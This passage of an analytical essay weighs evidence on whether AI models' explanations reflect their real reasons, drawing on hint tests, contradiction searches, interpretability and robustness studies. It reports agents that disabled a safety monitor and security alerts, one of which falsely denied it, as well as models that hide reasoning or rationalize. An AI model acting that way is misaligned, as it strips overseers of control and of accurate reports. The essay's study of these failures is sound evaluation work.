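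DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so it is not evidence of progress. Comparing older and newer models within Young's test is fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68% against 56% for the older QwQ-32B. Both comparisons suggest improvement, but two pairs of models are limited evidence.

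The kind of hint also mattered, as did the method of judging:

| What the hint claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believed it | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata listed it as correct | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
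| The automated grader expected it | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| It came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

The second method searches for phrases such as "the professor believes" and asks a panel of three models only when it finds none. Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. The gap in the second row therefore suggests that models often mentioned the professor's opinion without giving it as the reason for their answer. A user who read the reasoning would know about the opinion but might not realize that it had determined the answer.

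Chance may explain part of the low figure in the first row. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) that even meaningless extra text can change a model's answer. If a model switches to the hinted option by accident, there is no influence for its reasoning to acknowledge. Young's sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186 switches. If about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were accidental, and the reasoning in those cases didn't mention the hint, the true acknowledgment rate would be about 50% rather than 36%.

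### What users see

Models acknowledged hints far less often in their final answers, which may be all that users see, than in their reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognized. That may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation. Leaving out the reasons under those instructions doesn't mislead users about them. ESPAI's question is about whether users *can* learn the reasons, so a fair test would ask the model why it chose its answer and check the reply.

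All of Young's hints also pointed to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, tests with misleading hints make explanations look more complete than they usually are. Omitting a helpful hint can matter too. A doctor, for example, would want to know whether an AI system worked out a diagnosis from the scan or copied it from a colleague's note.

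Where a hint appears also affects whether a model mentions using it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares cues in the user's own message with cues in material that a software tool returns to the model. All 15 models tested were most likely to mention relying on a cue when the user had stated it openly, and least likely when a tool's output only implied it. Depending on the model, they followed a cue without mentioning it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool. This is worrying for AI agents because they get much of their information from web pages and files that the user never reads.

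### Evidence without planted hints

Experiments with planted hints show what happens when something improper influences a model, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments is a rationalization. The rate of such behavior reached 13% in one model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its written reasoning turned on.

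Claude's 0.04% in the search for contradictions is compatible with its 25% in Anthropic's hint test because the two percentages cover different cases. The hint test counts only cases where a hint had already changed the answer, while the search covers ordinary questions, most of which are unlikely to lead a model to rationalize. The search also misses any false explanation that doesn't lead to a contradiction, so the true rate of false explanations is probably higher than 0.04%.

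Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had models solve arithmetic problems directly, with or without meaningless filler text before the answer. The filler gives a model more steps of computation but no place to write down its work, so a reader can't see what it computes during those steps. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57%, while GPT-5.2 gained only three points on the same problems and lost two on multiplication.

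Future models could do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If developers rely heavily on such techniques, a model's written reasoning could explain its decisions less completely, even as those decisions improve.

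The most encouraging result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanations help predict its other answers. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would conclude about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. If the explanation gives the real reasons, it should improve the prediction. Explanations helped for every model tested, and a model's own explanations contained information that an outside observer couldn't supply.

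An explanation can pass this test and still leave out something important. If it raises correct predictions from 70% to 85%, it halves the predictor's errors, but the predictor is still wrong in 15% of cases. Such an explanation may be enough for monitoring. Young summarizes an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help people spot unsafe behavior even if it doesn't mirror everything the model computes. ESPAI sets a higher standard, because it requires the system to explain its decision correctly.

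### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could let researchers check a model's explanation without relying on what the model says. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If honest and dishonest answers produce different activations, a simple formula applied to those numbers might distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

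*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) shows how such a formula can fail. Small models with at most 9 billion parameters learned to give wrong answers on purpose. A formula fitted to their activations separated honest from dishonest behavior almost perfectly on the original questions (AUROC of at least 0.9997), but barely better than chance on reworded versions of other questions (AUROC between 0.52 and 0.59). The formula apparently relied mostly on how the questions were phrased.

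The experiment shows that a lie detector needs testing on unfamiliar wording before anyone relies on it. But one experiment on small models with artificial dishonesty can't show that interpretability will fail on larger models.

Researchers can also test the written reasoning by tampering with it. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarizes, cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. If corrupting a crucial step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely by task.

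Even a dependable method might not satisfy ESPAI's question by itself, because few users could run the analysis. Interpretability would help indirectly, by letting specialists find out which systems' explanations deserve trust.

### An agent's false account of its own work

AAAI's definition of trustworthiness includes respect for human values, so it also covers conduct. Conduct matters more with AI agents, which act on computer systems and then tell the user what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a program's connection to a safety monitor while moving the program to a new version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the connection, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

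OpenAI disclosed a second incident at the same time, in which an agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team. The company reported that in both cases the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish the task rather than hostile to oversight, but acknowledged that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the incidents occurred during internal coding work and that the company did not rank them among its most severe.

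OpenAI's interpretation would explain why the agent removed the monitor better than it would explain the denial. Removing an obstacle can help an agent finish a job, but an honest report afterwards would not have undone the work. The agent may have lied, or it may have produced a false summary the same way a chatbot produces a false birthday. Either way, the user needed to know that the monitor was missing.

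Grace and colleagues report that, of the eleven traits ESPAI's respondents rated for 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median answer below even odds. If OpenAI is right about over-persistence, its incidents are closer to finding unexpected ways to achieve goals, a trait most respondents did expect, and are not examples of seeking power.

The disclosure proves that such failures happen outside deliberately designed tests, but it can't show how often, because the number of comparable tasks is missing. One false denial in 10,000 tasks would be a thousand times the rate of one in 10 million. OpenAI could also report only the failures it had found. An agent that weakens monitoring and then denies it makes the failure harder to find, so the known cases may be a small share of the total. More disclosures next year could mean that agents had become less dependable, that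 companies used more of them, or that investigators had become better at catching failures.

A controlled test can measure how often a problem occurs, because the testers know how many tasks they set and check every result. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. If agents behave the same way in tests as they do in real use, the results would be more useful for judging the surveys' forecasts than a longer list of incidents.

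### Irrelevant text and reworded questions

A robust model should give the same answer when a question changes in a way that doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this by placing about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of questions. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it to compare the probability of a right answer.

If extra text lowers that probability from 90% to 60% on one question and raises it from 40% to 70% on another, average accuracy stays at 65%, although both questions have moved by 30 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average size of the change per question, whether up or down, and the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions. For both measures, they subtracted the change that chance alone would produce. These are their results on SimpleQA Verified, in percentage points:

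| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy | Average change per question | Average drop in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

On the worst-affected tenth of questions, gibberish lowered Mistral Large 3's chance of answering correctly by more than 50 percentage points. That loss alone would have lowered overall accuracy by about five points, but gains on other questions offset most of it, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The overall figure therefore understates the risk to someone who asks a single important question.

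GPT-5.5 was much steadier, which shows that higher accuracy and robustness can occur together, though they don't always. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 20 points higher on MMLU after the later stages of training, but the average drop in its worst-affected tenth grew from 25 to 41 points.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, the drop in its worst-affected tenth shrank from 20 points to 6 on the mostly academic questions of MMLU-Pro, but only from 12 to 8 on SimpleQA Verified. Reasoning can correct an arithmetic error more easily than it can supply a fact the model can't recall. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst drops further.

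Different models also made errors on different questions, and the average correlation between their errors was zero. A second model might therefore catch many of these errors, which supports Kautz's hope that AI agents will improve factuality by checking one another.

Rewording a question has a similar effect. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 mostly older models on questions and their paraphrases. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but for some models, rewording changed whether the answer was judged correct on up to 23% of questions. Models often got at least one version right, so in many cases they had the knowledge, and the wording determined whether they produced it. Having a model paraphrase the question for itself recovered some of the correct answers it had missed.

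### What would settle ESPAI's question

The strongest evidence for the doubters so far is that models often leave out what influenced them when they explain their answers, particularly when a hint is helpful or comes from a tool. The evidence for progress comes from the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models and from the finding that explanations help predict behavior. Neither side's evidence is conclusive, because most of these tests used models from 2025 or early 2026, while ESPAI's question is about typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028.

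A convincing test at the end of 2028 would use the leading systems as ordinary users get them. Testers would ask each system to make a choice and then explain it. In some questions, they would plant helpful or misleading influences in the user's message or in a file. They would repeat each question many times, with irrelevant text as a control, to check that the influence had changed the answer.

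They would also need to test reasons that nobody planted. For example, when a bank's system attributes a refused loan to the applicant's income, testers can raise only the income, then restore it and change only the neighborhood, to see which change reverses the decision.

Finally, people would have to understand the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) offers a test in which people predict a model's answers before and after reading its explanations. If their predictions don't improve, the explanations have failed users, even if a specialist could defend every sentence.

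ESPAI set no pass mark, so the testers should choose one before they see any results. If the leading systems named the real influence 95% of the time and users could predict their behavior well, few people would side with the doubters. If the rate were below 50%, the doubters would clearly be right. At 80%, most explanations would give the true reasons, but users couldn't tell which ones didn't, and respondents who answered the same question in 2023 could reasonably disagree about the answer.
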